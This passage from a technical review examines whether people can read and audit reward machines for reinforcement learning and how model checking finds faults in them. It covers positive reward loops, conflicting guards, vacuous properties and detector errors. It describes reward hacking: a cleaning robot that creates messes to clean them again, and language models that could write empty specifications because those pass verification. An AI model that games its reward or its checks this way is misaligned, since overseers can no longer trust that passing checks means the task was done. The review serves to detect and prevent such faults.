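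People were about equally accurate on valid and invalid specifications in this experiment, so the bias towards approval did not reappear. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to draw winning runs, but took these as proof that every run would win.

One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A reader who does this looks for the worst run the specification permits. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might be good at this, because their work trains them to find cases that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. They also suggest having software find such cases and show them to the reader, which is close to what a model checker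 does.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Many misreadings of temporal logic come from particular words. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues catalogued these misconceptions in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), using four surveys of 158 students and 29 researchers. The project began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic.

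The most common misreading concerns "until". Consider a rule for the office robot:

(not office) until coffee

In linear temporal logic, the most widely used version, "x until y" means that y must become true at some step and x must be true at every step before that. Suppose the robot wanders the corridors forever and never finds the coffee or the office, so its label trace is ⟨{ }, { }, { }, …⟩. The robot has broken the rule, because "coffee" never became true. Many readers would say that it obeyed the rule, because it never entered the office without coffee.

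The mistake is understandable because, in everyday English, someone who promises not to open a door until the bell rings keeps that promise even if the bell never rings. Half of the 57 students in one survey made this mistake when translating formulas into English. So did nine of the 11 students whom Greenman and colleagues interviewed, and two of the researchers themselves. An auditor who makes this mistake will read the rule only as a restriction and miss that it also sets a goal.

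Some readers wrongly assume that "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk on putting the catalogue to use, compares this reading with one without that condition. With the added condition, the robot would have to be in the office at the step when it picks up the coffee.

Overall, students mistranslated 23% to 24% of the formulas into English, and researchers 15%. Both did worse in the other direction. Students got 47% of the formulas wrong when they had to write them from an English description, and researchers got 28% wrong. A typical attempt to say "the red light is on in exactly one state" was

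eventually(red and next(always(not red)))

This formula also allows the light to flash several times, as long as it eventually goes off for good. The people who wrote it seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

The difference between reading and writing matters for a machine audit because an auditor who uses a model checker has to write the property to be checked. If the auditor makes the same mistake as the designer, the check will pass. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the catalogue to runs that end, as most reinforcement learning episodes do.

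Specifications written in restricted English avoid logical symbols, but readers can still misinterpret them. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested a language of fixed sentence patterns, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", each with an exact meaning in logic. Participants, many of them software and automotive engineers, looked at charts showing when R and S were true and decided whether each chart satisfied the sentence. Those with no training in the language were right 75% of the time, and those with some training 79%. Success correlated strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65) but hardly at all with experience in writing requirements.

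Participants did much worse on a few questions than the averages suggest. On four of the 68 questions, fewer than one participant in five was right, and all four sentences contained the phrase "once R becomes satisfied". Henkel and colleagues had already marked this phrase as ambiguous, because it is unclear whether it covers an R that is true from the start. Event names in a reward machine can be ambiguous in the same way. "Door open" could mean that the door is open at this step or that it has just opened, and a machine that rewards the event would give very different total rewards under the two readings.

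### Reading rewards

People do better in some experiments with rewards, but there are few such experiments. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that researchers had no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand a reward.

The most encouraging results come from *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which compared two ways of telling a robot what to do. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the exit". A reward is a table that gives points for taking a certain action while a certain fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Most of the participants had never taken a course in AI. The three tasks involved a robot with a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and charge its battery.

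In the reading test, 15 people saw a goal or a reward for each task and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, a difference of one answer out of 45. Most still said goals were easier to read.

Another 15 people watched a video and had to write a goal or a reward that would produce the behaviour in it. Only 18% of the goals and 47% of the rewards were correct. The most common mistake with goals was to list something that was true only in the middle of the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. When Rani and colleagues edited the videos to show when facts stopped being true, accuracy rose to 73% for goals and 67% for rewards, but only five people took part in that version. In another variation, which awarded points for facts alone, accuracy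 was 67% for both.

So non-experts handled rewards about as well as goals, though writing rewards took them more time and effort. The mistake with the suitcase favours reward machines, because people described the task as a sequence of steps, which a reward machine can express but a goal can't. Rani and colleagues suggest that reward machines might be a good interface for non-experts.

These results come from easy tasks, each with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. The robots couldn't get stuck in a loop, so no participant had to notice a reward that an agent could collect over and over, like the one in the Meta-World machine.

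Experts did much worse when they had to predict what a reward would lead to. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The agent must eat to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Participants also saw an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, with videos. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better.

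With only the reward functions and the ranked runs, the participants chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More than half of them did no better than chance. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". Six of the 11 spent longer without extra help than with it and still did worse.

The extra help was an alignment score, which measures how far a reward agrees with the expert's ranking. If there are no ties, the score is

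(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs of outcomes that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example. A reward assigns a total of 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked, and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks the gamble above staying parked. A sensible person would rank them the other way round. The four outcomes form six pairs, and the reward agrees with the person on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

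Participants who saw this score chose correctly 93% of the time, and a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Potential shaping also doesn't change the score if all the runs begin in the same way, so the score would be identical for the two versions of the coffee machine whose rewards look so different.

This improvement is good news for reward design, but it is weak evidence that people can read and check reward functions, because participants could succeed by choosing the reward with the higher score without understanding either one. The expert's ranking was also unusually reliable, because Muslimani and colleagues generated it from the same measure they used to judge the trained agents. A real expert would make some mistakes, which would introduce errors into the score.

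### Reading state diagrams

These participants read formulas, sentences, decision trees or tables of numbers, not reward machines, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to diagrams with circles and arrows.

A diagram prevents some of the misreadings. The rule "(not office) until coffee" becomes a machine that waits in its first state, gives a reward of 1 when the agent gets coffee, and ends without reward if the agent enters the office first. A reader can see, without remembering a special meaning of "until", that an agent that wanders forever stays in the first state and earns nothing.

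The basics are also easy to learn. In *Teaching Interaction using State Diagrams* (2022), pupils in grades 4 and 5 could convert state diagrams between representations, although they found some conversions harder than others. They also had some grasp of which states can be reached from which.

The best evidence on adults comes from software engineering, where designers draw state diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments with diagrams of 10 to 25 states. The experiments tested whether grouping related states inside a larger box, called a composite state, helps people understand the diagrams. The results also show how accurately people read the diagrams in general.

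| Readers | System in the diagram | Correct answers (range of group averages) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 fourth-year students | Cash machine, phone call | 93–97% |
| 178 second-year students | Cash machine, phone call | 90–97% |
| 14 PhD students | Cash machine, alarm clock | 68–87% |
| 13 undergraduates | Cash machine, alarm clock | 87–95% |
| 24 professionals | Digital watch | 64–75% |

The professionals had harder questions about a more complicated system, and only half of them had used UML in a real project. After Cruz-Lemus and colleagues took the diagram away, the professionals solved 26% to 37% of a set of problems about how the watch worked. A reviewer who approves a machine and later has to remember what it does may have similar trouble.

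Composite states slightly reduced accuracy in the five experiments combined, but they helped the professionals. These results suggest that grouping the states of a large reward machine to make it easier to read would help some readers and hinder others.

The scores above 90% are much higher than the 45% for capture the flag, but the questions were different. In *Evaluating the Effect of Composite States on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams*, an earlier paper on the first two groups, Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues report that they asked readers which state the system would reach after certain events, or what the shortest sequence of events was from one state to another. A reader can answer the first kind of question by following the arrows from state to state, whereas a participant in capture the flag had to consider every plan that the specification allowed.

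This difference probably matters more than the notation. People also followed a single run when they matched charts to sentences, and they were 75% to 79% accurate. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions in which Greenman's participants judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula. These participants, too, did better than the capture-the-flag players, though part of the gap may be because they had more training and only two answers to choose from. They were less reliable when the run violated the formula.

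An auditor needs to trace expected paths and also notice cases that the diagram doesn't show. Tracing the coffee task's automaton from "coffee" to "office" is easy, and most people would get the reward right. It is harder to notice that the 2018 version would also give the reward for a label containing both "office" and "decoration", because no arrow mentions that combination. The UML questions did not test whether people notice such cases, and they had no rewards to add up or discount.

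People can also misunderstand what state diagrams represent. In interviews for *We Do Not Understand What It Says* (2022), students most often named UML state machine diagrams and activity diagrams as confusing, partly because they mixed up the purposes of the two. A reader of a reward machine could similarly mistake the arrows for the agent's plan, although they describe only the reward.

### An experiment on reward machines

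A literature search found no user study of reward machines. An experiment that directly tested whether people can read and check them would take little effort to run, because software can calculate the right answer to every question.

The participants should be people who might do these audits, such as reinforcement learning engineers and specialists in the task. Each would review a few dozen machines with three to 12 states, half of them containing one planted fault. The faults should be kinds that have occurred in published machines: a condition missing from a guard, a loop whose rewards add up to a positive total, two guards that can be true at once, or a reward on the wrong arrow.

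One group would see diagrams and another would see the same rewards as ordinary program code. This comparison is essential, because the usual claim is that reward machines are easier to read than code. If accuracy varies between people as much as it did in capture the flag, detecting a difference of ten points between two formats would take about 63 people per format. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.)

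For each machine, every participant would calculate the total reward for a given label trace, decide whether any sequence of events with a bad outcome could earn as much as doing the task properly, and predict which of two routes a well-trained agent would prefer. Having the same people do all three would show whether they can follow single runs and still miss faults, which the existing experiments suggest but can't establish.

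Half of the participants should see meaningful event names and the other half should see names like "x17". Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things. Good names might therefore help people understand a correct machine but also make them overlook errors in a faulty one, because they would read it as what they assume the designer meant.

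The results should give the share of faults people catch separately from the share of sound machines they wrongly reject. If half the machines are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything would be 50% accurate without catching a single fault. Another group should review a set in which only one machine in ten is faulty, since real reviewers may see mostly sound machines and grow less careful.

The premise would have real support if people reading diagrams caught clearly more faults than people reading code, and missed few. If they traced single runs well but missed the faults, people could still use diagrams to discuss what a task should reward, but they would need software to search for faults.

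## Model checking a reward machine

A model checker can search a state diagram for runs that go wrong, which people are poor at noticing. A person then only has to follow the faulty run it finds, and people are good at following a single run.

### From a rule to a counterexample

Under one rule, the reward machine for the coffee task must never give a reward after the agent has broken a decoration. The 2018 version violates this rule, and a model checker finds the violation in five steps.

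1. A person writes the rule in temporal logic: always (decoration → always (reward = 0)). The arrow means "implies". "Always" includes the present step, so the rule also forbids a reward on the very step that breaks the decoration.
2. The software builds an automaton that recognises violations. It starts in a state called "intact", moves to "broken" when a decoration breaks, and moves to "violated" if a reward arrives on that step or later.
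3. The software combines this automaton with the reward machine. Both react to the same labels, so each state of the combination is a pair, such as (u₁, intact).
4. It searches outwards from the starting pair, (u₀, intact), and tries every label in each new pair. Three events (coffee, office and decoration) give 2³ = 8 labels.
5. If the search arrives at a pair that contains "violated", the software returns the labels along the path as a counterexample.

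On the 2018 machine, this happens at the second label:

⟨{coffee}, {office, decoration}⟩

On the later version, the search finds only four pairs.

| Pair | What leads there |
|---|---|
| (u₀, intact) | the start |
| (u₁, intact) | picking up coffee |
| (end, intact) | delivering the coffee |
| (end, broken) | breaking a decoration |

Two of these pairs have arrows leading out, so the software has only 2 × 8 = 16 moves to check. Checking them proves the rule for every label trace, however long, because no trace can leave the four pairs.

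The combination of the two automata is called a product. Watanabe, Kori and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Denotational Product Construction for Temporal Verification of Effectful Higher-Order Programs* that it is widely used because it turns a question about the order of events into a question about which states a system can reach, which ordinary search can answer.

Rules that require something to happen eventually need a slightly different search. An agent breaks the rule "the agent eventually receives a reward" only by going without one forever, so no single step breaks it. The software looks for a loop without a reward and returns the loop and the path to it. For the coffee machine, it would return the empty label repeated forever, which describes an agent that wanders the corridors.

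According to *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025), finding such a counterexample takes time at worst proportional to n₁ × n₂ × m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of states in the two automata and m is the number of labels. This product is tiny for the coffee machine. But m doubles with every added event, and 20 events give more than a million labels, so practical tools usually treat guards as formulas instead of listing the labels.

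### Checks that need no knowledge of the task

Some faults are faults in any reward machine, so software can look for them without a rule from the designer.

The simplest defect is an unreachable state. The software follows the arrows from the initial state u₀, ignoring any whose guard no label can satisfy, and lists the states it never visits. If one of these is the state for a failed task, the machine can never apply the penalty shown in the diagram.

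Missing and conflicting guards are nearly as easy to find. For each state, a SAT solver can look for a label that satisfies none of the guards on the outgoing arrows, which would leave the machine with no defined next move. It can also look for a label that satisfies two guards whose arrows lead to different states. The Meta-World machine has this kind of conflict when the gripper is both near an object and holding it.

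A missing "not" can cause a conflict, as *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) illustrates with a machine for making a book. Two arrows leave the first state. One requires the first event without the second, and the other requires the second event. If the designer leaves out "without the second", a label with both events satisfies the conditions on both arrows.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) reports this fault in the published reward machines for CraftWorld, a standard test environment. In the machines for tasks 5 to 10, the agent could bring about events a and b in either order. One arrow required a and another required b, so when both happened on the same step, both guards were true and the machine had two possible next states.

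Hsiung and colleagues repaired the machines by adding a state for that case. From the new state, the agent moves on when a or b happens again. This keeps what the original arrows implied, but a designer who only wanted both things done might have let the agent move on immediately. A checker can find the conflict, but choosing between these repairs requires knowing what the task was for.

Software can also compare two machines by running both on the same labels and searching for a pair of states in which they give different rewards. If machines with n₁ and n₂ states ever give different rewards, they do so on some sequence of at most n₁ × n₂ labels, because the shortest such sequence never visits the same pair of states twice.

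In November 2026, Parac and Ardon made a similar comparison between reward machines written by a language model and those written by an expert. The model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks, using event names it had chosen. They listed the label sequences of up to 15 steps that complete the task under each machine and under the expert's. The lists matched in 114 of 120 cases, and the other six machines were malformed, for example because their guards conflicted.

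In another version of the test, the model had the expert's event names. It matched the expert every time when it wrote a small machine for each part of the task and software combined them. When it wrote the whole machine at once, it failed all ten attempts on three of the four robot-arm tasks, which the agent could complete in more than one order. These comparisons cover only which sequences finish the task, so they would miss differences in rewards along the way.

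Random testing is weaker than an exhaustive comparison. Hsiung and colleagues calculate how many random sequences a learning algorithm needs to test when checking its machine against the correct one. The first round takes 369 sequences to give 95% confidence that the two machines disagree on at most 1% of sequences. But the guarantee applies only to sequences like those in the sample. Their sequences averaged five steps, and only about 1.4% had 20 or more, so the tests could easily miss a fault that appears late in a task.

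Exhaustive checks can also raise false alarms about incentives. The rewritten coffee machine, which gives a reward of 1 for breaking a decoration, fails the rule about broken decorations and differs from the original on its first step. Yet it ranks every course of action exactly as the original does. To recognise such harmless differences, the software can look for a potential Φ that satisfies

r′ − r = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

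for every arrow from u to u′, where r and r′ are the rewards in the two machines. These are linear equations with one unknown per machine state, so they are quick to solve.

In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues ask a language model to find many of these faults by reading the machine. *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026), which converts between two kinds of robot controller, also uses a language model to look for dangling states and incomplete coverage, and only then uses a model checker, NuSMV, to compare the two controllers' behaviour. Exact algorithms for these structural faults are short and miss nothing, so there is little reason to rely on a language model to find them. These algorithms can't replace the critic in ARM-FM for one task, suggesting events the designer forgot, because those events don't appear in the machine being searched.

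### Loops that pay for ever

*MoVEMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it cleans something up. The robot might learn to make a mess so that it can clean it up again. A small reward machine illustrates the problem.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | robot cleans up the mess | clean | 1 |
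| clean | robot makes a new mess | dirty | 0 |
| clean | robot returns to its dock | end | 5 |

The designer probably expects the robot to clean the room and collect the completion bonus of 5. Suppose, though, that making a mess and cleaning it up takes ten steps, with the reward on the tenth, and that the discount factor is 0.99. Starting from a clean room, repeating this for ever is worth

0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹ + 0.99²⁹ + … = 0.99⁹ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.55.

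The bonus is worth 5 at most, even if the dock is one step away. The robot faces the same choice after every round, so the best policy never returns to the dock.

A cycle search finds this loop by calculating the highest total reward the robot can collect on the way to each state. In each round, it extends the best paths so far by one arrow. A dash means no path has reached that state yet.

| Round | dirty | clean | end |
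|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

With three states, a path that never repeats a state has at most two arrows, so the first two rounds cover all such paths. The total for "clean" still rises in the third round, so the path must contain a loop with a positive total. Tracing the path backwards shows that the loop goes from clean to dirty and back to clean. This method is the Bellman–Ford algorithm with the signs reversed, and it would find the loop in the Meta-World machine just as quickly.

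An agent may not prefer a positive loop to finishing the task. At a discount factor of 0.98, the cleaning loop is worth only about 4.56, so a robot next to its dock does better to finish. The loop's value also depends on how many steps it takes, which the reward machine doesn't specify. The figure of ten steps comes from knowledge of the robot and the room. If each arrow took a single step, the loop would be worth almost 50 at the original discount factor.

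Parac and Ardon use a related calculation to guide training. They compute the value of each machine state from the machine alone, treating each arrow as one action. They use a lower discount factor than the agent's because the agent usually needs many steps to follow an arrow. An auditor could use the same calculation to check whether the most valuable route from each state leads to the end of the task or around a loop.

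Some loops are meant to give reward forever. The patrol machine, which rewards repeated laps through the same rooms, has the same structure as the cleaning machine, so a person has to say which loop is a mistake. For the cleaning robot, the designer could subtract 1 for each new mess. If the mess comes on the first step of a ten-step round, the round is then worth −1 + 0.99⁹, or about −0.09, and the robot gains nothing by repeating it.

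### A driving reward checked in 2018

Mallozzi and colleagues built the most complete early example of a model-checked reward. In their method, MoVEMo, the designer draws the reward as a set of automata, checks it in the UPPAAL model checker, and corrects it until every property holds. Software then turns the automata into a program that gives the agent its rewards.

The test used a simulated racing car. The agent controlled the steering, accelerator and brake, and the reward covered five goals: staying in the middle of the road, driving at 100 km/h on straight stretches, avoiding damage, not getting stuck, and keeping away from other cars. Each goal had its own automaton, whose states stood for situations such as "centre of the road" or "off the road to the left". Each state gave a reward based on how well the car was meeting that goal, and the system combined these rewards into a single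 number. The guards and rewards used measured quantities such as speed, so these automata are richer than simple reward machines.

UPPAAL also needed a model of the signals coming from the car. Mallozzi and colleagues gave each signal a range and divided it into steps so that the model checker could try every combination. The proof therefore covers only the values at these steps, but the simulator can also produce values between them.

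The checked model had six automata with 21 states in total. The five goals as described would need eight automata, because the last goal has one for each side of the car. The check may therefore not have covered the whole reward.

Mallozzi and colleagues report that checking helped them fix mistakes in the reward, although they don't describe the mistakes. They print two of the properties. In words close to their notation, the first is

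always ((on a straight road and goal speed − speed > 10) → speed reward < 0).

The paper explains the formula as requiring a negative speed reward whenever the car's speed is more than 10 km/h from the goal. But the formula covers only a car that is too slow. If the goal is 100 km/h and the car is going 150 km/h, the difference is 100 − 150 = −50, which is not greater than 10, so the formula doesn't require a negative reward. A reward that encouraged the car to speed could therefore pass this check.

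After the check, software used a tool called LARVA to translate the model into a monitor, a program that ran alongside the learning agent. Guards carried over directly, messages between automata became events from the simulator, clocks became timers, and updates to the reward variable became rewards sent to the agent. Automatic translation is a good safeguard against the problem with the Craftium machine, whose published version apparently differed from the one that ran. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the translation rules but don't prove them correct, so the guarantee also depends on the translator being correct.

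They compared the resulting reward with a benchmark formula that favours speed along the track and penalises sideways motion and distance from the centre. In each trial, the agent had to learn to drive and complete 20 laps. The table gives averages over 100 trials.

| Measure | No opponents: benchmark | No opponents: automata | Opponents: benchmark | Opponents: automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to complete 20 laps | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
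| Training episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| Time in the centre | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

The agent learned faster with the automata, especially on an empty track. This is evidence that a more detailed reward helps, but not that model checking does, because the experiment didn't include an agent trained on the uncorrected automata. The benchmark also had no terms for damage or getting stuck.

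In traffic, the agent with the checked reward spent more time stuck, even though one of its automata penalised getting stuck. The two printed properties concern whether rewards are positive or negative in particular situations. Both could hold however often the car got stuck, so checking what a trained agent does is a separate task.

### Properties that are true but empty

The second printed property is meant to say that the overall reward is positive when the car is undamaged, in the centre of a straight road, and within 10 km/h of the goal speed. The formula is

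always ((centre of the road and on a straight road and no damage and speed error < 10 and goal speed − speed > 10) → combined reward > 0).

Mallozzi and colleagues never define "speed error", but in their explanation it most naturally means the gap between the goal speed and the actual speed. On that reading, the premise requires the gap to be both less than 10 and more than 10, which is impossible. An implication with an impossible premise is vacuously true, whatever its conclusion, so the property would pass model checking even if every reward were negative.

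"Speed error" could also mean speed minus goal speed, which reverses the sign. The premise can then be true, but only when the car is below 90 km/h. The property would require a positive reward for a car that is too slow, and would not cover one close to the goal speed. So the formula fails to express the stated requirement under either definition. This may be only a misprint, in which case they checked a different formula.

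Contradictions of this kind are easy to overlook. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, one of whom gave almost the same example. The engineer wrote that anyone can see that x < 10 and x > 20 conflict, but that the conflict is hard to find if one x becomes y and a line elsewhere links the two.

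An auditor can easily test for empty properties by asking the model checker whether any run makes the premise true. If none does, the property is vacuous, and passing the check means nothing. The auditor can also replace the conclusion with something impossible, such as "reward > 0 and reward < 0", and check again. A meaningful property should now fail.

Empty properties become more likely when an AI model writes them and is rewarded if they pass the check. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications for programs. A specification that sets a condition no input can meet passes verification without constraining the program, and it could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. SpecRL therefore gives such specifications a score of zero. A company that trained a model to write reward machines together with their properties would need a similar rule.

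### Reading a counterexample

A counterexample replaces the task that people found hard in the capture-the-flag experiment with one they do well. To check ⟨{coffee}, {office, decoration}⟩, for example, a reader only has to follow two arrows in the reward machine.

Counterexamples from industrial systems are harder to read. Besides their survey, Kaleeswaran and colleagues tested 13 Bosch engineers who had some background in formal methods. The engineers first saw a model checker's raw output for an airbag system, which was a long logical formula and a list of variables whose values changed from state to state. They then saw an explained counterexample for a power steering system. It listed the conflicting requirements in structured English, the components they belonged to, and the state and variable where things went wrong.

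| Result (out of 13 engineers) | Raw output | Explained counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified both faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified every inconsistent requirement | 4 | 9 |
| Gave a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The explanation probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. There was no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for part of the improvement, but the second system was also more complicated, which should have made the task harder. The explanation listed the inconsistent requirements, so identifying them was partly copying, although the researchers had highlighted the requirements in the raw output too.

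Four of the 13 still didn't give a correct fix after reading the explanation. One participant pointed out that a person can know where a conflict is without knowing how to remove it while keeping the intended behaviour. Repairing the CraftWorld machines raised the same difficulty.

Counterexamples also help language models correct their own work. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested a language model on 65 safety questions about a dialysis machine. When an answer was wrong, the model received either the requirements it had violated or a concrete situation in which the answer failed. Results were 18.5 percentage points better with the concrete situation. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), a language model writes a formal model, a model checker tests it, and the counterexample goes back to the language model. The process stops after five rounds, because more rounds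 brought little improvement, and the user then receives the latest formal model and counterexample.

Neither system writes reward machines, and a search of recent preprints found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that runs a model checker on one. But ARM-FM already sends its critic's comments back to the model that wrote the machine, and it could send a model checker's output back in the same way. A message such as "approach, grasp and drop earns 0.20 and can repeat for ever" would be more useful than a general instruction to avoid reward hacking.

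### Impossible traces and missing questions

A model checker that has only the reward machine considers every sequence of labels, including many that can't happen. The counterexample for the 2018 coffee machine requires a decoration in the office. The original map had none, so the counterexample is a false alarm there, but it would reveal a real fault on a map that had one.

In one of Parac and Ardon's test environments, each object has one of three colours and one of two shapes. The machine has an event for each colour and each shape, so there are five events and 32 possible labels. Only seven can occur: the empty label and one for each combination of colour and shape. The other 25, such as "red and green", can only produce false alarms.

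The remedy is to add a model of the environment to the product, so that the search follows only sequences the environment allows. This model can be as simple as a list of forbidden labels or as detailed as a full map with the agent's possible moves. Watanabe and colleagues explain that if the model includes probabilities, the same construction can give the probability of a violation instead of a yes-or-no answer.

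If a machine never rewards a broken decoration on any label trace, it never does so on the possible ones either, so the auditor can prove this without a map. When a proof relies on a map, an error in the map can hide a real violation. For example, the 2018 machine passes the check if the auditor specifies that no square ever has two marks, but that result stops being valid when somebody puts a vase in the office, because the office square then has two marks.

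Checking a reward machine alone can prove that no trace earns a forbidden reward, but proving that the agent can earn the intended reward also requires a map of the environment. For example, the reward machine for the coffee task has a path to the reward, so it would pass a check that the task can be completed, even if the only coffee is behind a locked door.

An exhaustive search may also be impossible for more expressive machines. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends reward machines with variables, so that a reward can depend on a count or on a value the agent saw earlier. Such a machine can have infinitely many states, so a search that visits them one at a time might never finish. The designer would then have to limit the variables or use methods that handle whole sets of values at once.

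Finally, someone has to choose which properties to check. Software can look for unreachable states and conflicting guards in any machine, but it will check whether a reward encourages speeding only if someone specifies that property. A safety engineer in the Bosch survey called writing correct specifications the harder part, and saw no benefit in making a flawed one consistent. The mistakes students and researchers made when translating English into temporal logic also suggest that correct specifications are hard to write.

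One precaution is to try each formula on a few hand-written cases before using it on the machine. For the second driving property, the obvious case is an undamaged car in the middle of a straight road at 95 km/h. This case fits the property's description in words, but the car's speed is only 5 km/h from the goal, so the premise of the printed formula is false and the property doesn't apply.

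## Errors in the event detectors that feed the machine

The proof that the coffee machine never gives a reward after a broken decoration covers only the labels the machine receives. These labels, such as "decoration", come from the labelling function and are the machine's only input. If the agent breaks a vase and the detector misses it, the machine stays in u₁ and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. The proof is still correct because this label trace contains no broken decoration.

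An auditor needs the detectors' error rates to turn such a proof into a claim about the office. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the machine has three events, and each detector is wrong on 0.1% of steps. The chance of at least one error in the label trace is then at most 50 × 3 × 0.001 = 15%, so the proved rule holds for real decorations in at least 85% of episodes. The true figure is probably higher because many errors are harmless, but model checking can't determine it.

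### Paying for false events and acting on them

A detector can feed the reward, the agent's estimate of the machine state, or both, and the consequences differ.

If the reward depends on a detector that reports false events, the agent is rewarded for those events, as when the detector mistakes an empty brown cup for coffee. ARM-FM has this risk because its generated detectors determine the rewards the machine gives.

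A detector can also feed only the agent's belief about the machine state. A company might train a robot at a site with extra sensors that give the correct reward, then deploy it with only its own camera. The robot never earns reward in training for a false event, but it may still wrongly believe that it has coffee.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this second arrangement and proves that, under it, the choice of detector does not change the optimal policy. The detector's output is calculated from what the agent has already observed, so an ideal agent could ignore a bad detector and work from its observations. Real agents fall short of this ideal, and a bad detector can cause them to make serious mistakes.

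### Gold and pyrite

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a mining robot as an example. The robot moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. Its reward machine has the same structure as the one for the coffee task, with "gold" in place of "coffee" and "depot" in place of "office". In the 2024 version, four cells contain gold and two contain pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. It has only a probability that each cell contains gold, and for one of the pyrite cells that probability is 0.6.

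Thresholding, the simplest way to use these probabilities, treats any event with a probability of at least 50% as true. When the robot digs in the 0.6 cell, which holds pyrite, its estimate of the machine state moves to "has gold". Nothing later corrects the mistake, because each estimate starts from the previous one. The trained robots typically dug in this nearby cell and went straight to the depot with the pyrite.

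Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state instead. If b is the current belief that the robot has gold, a dig in a cell with probability 0.3 changes it to

b + (1 − b) × 0.3.

The belief is 0.3 after the first dig, 0.51 after the second, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after the k-th, so ten digs in the same cell bring it to about 0.97. The correct belief is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The formula would be right for ten cells with independent contents, but here all ten readings share one error, and the formula counts them as ten pieces of evidence.

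In both papers, robots trained with this method dug repeatedly in one cell before going to the depot, even though their training rewards were correct. A probable reason is that the robots estimated the value of a situation by averaging over machine states, weighted by belief, so anything that raised the belief in "has gold" also raised the estimated value. Digging also carried no penalty, since only moves were penalized.

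### Three ways to estimate the machine state

The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the machine state directly from the whole history. In the mining task, this means updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell. In larger environments, a neural network with memory learns the prediction from recorded episodes in which the true machine state is known.

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if some ideal detector would make its belief exactly right after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe the full state of the environment, since an ideal detector then makes no errors. Only temporal dependency modelling remains consistent when part of the state is hidden.

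Thresholding fails because it can't express uncertainty. If a hidden coin toss decides whether an event occurs, the correct probability is 50%, but thresholding must treat the event as either having happened or not.

Independent updating can fail even when the detector's probabilities are correct. Suppose the agent first sees nothing informative and correctly assigns a 50% probability to the event having occurred. It then sees proof that the event never occurred. The probability should drop to zero, but the machine has no transition back from the state that follows the event, so the update cannot lower it.

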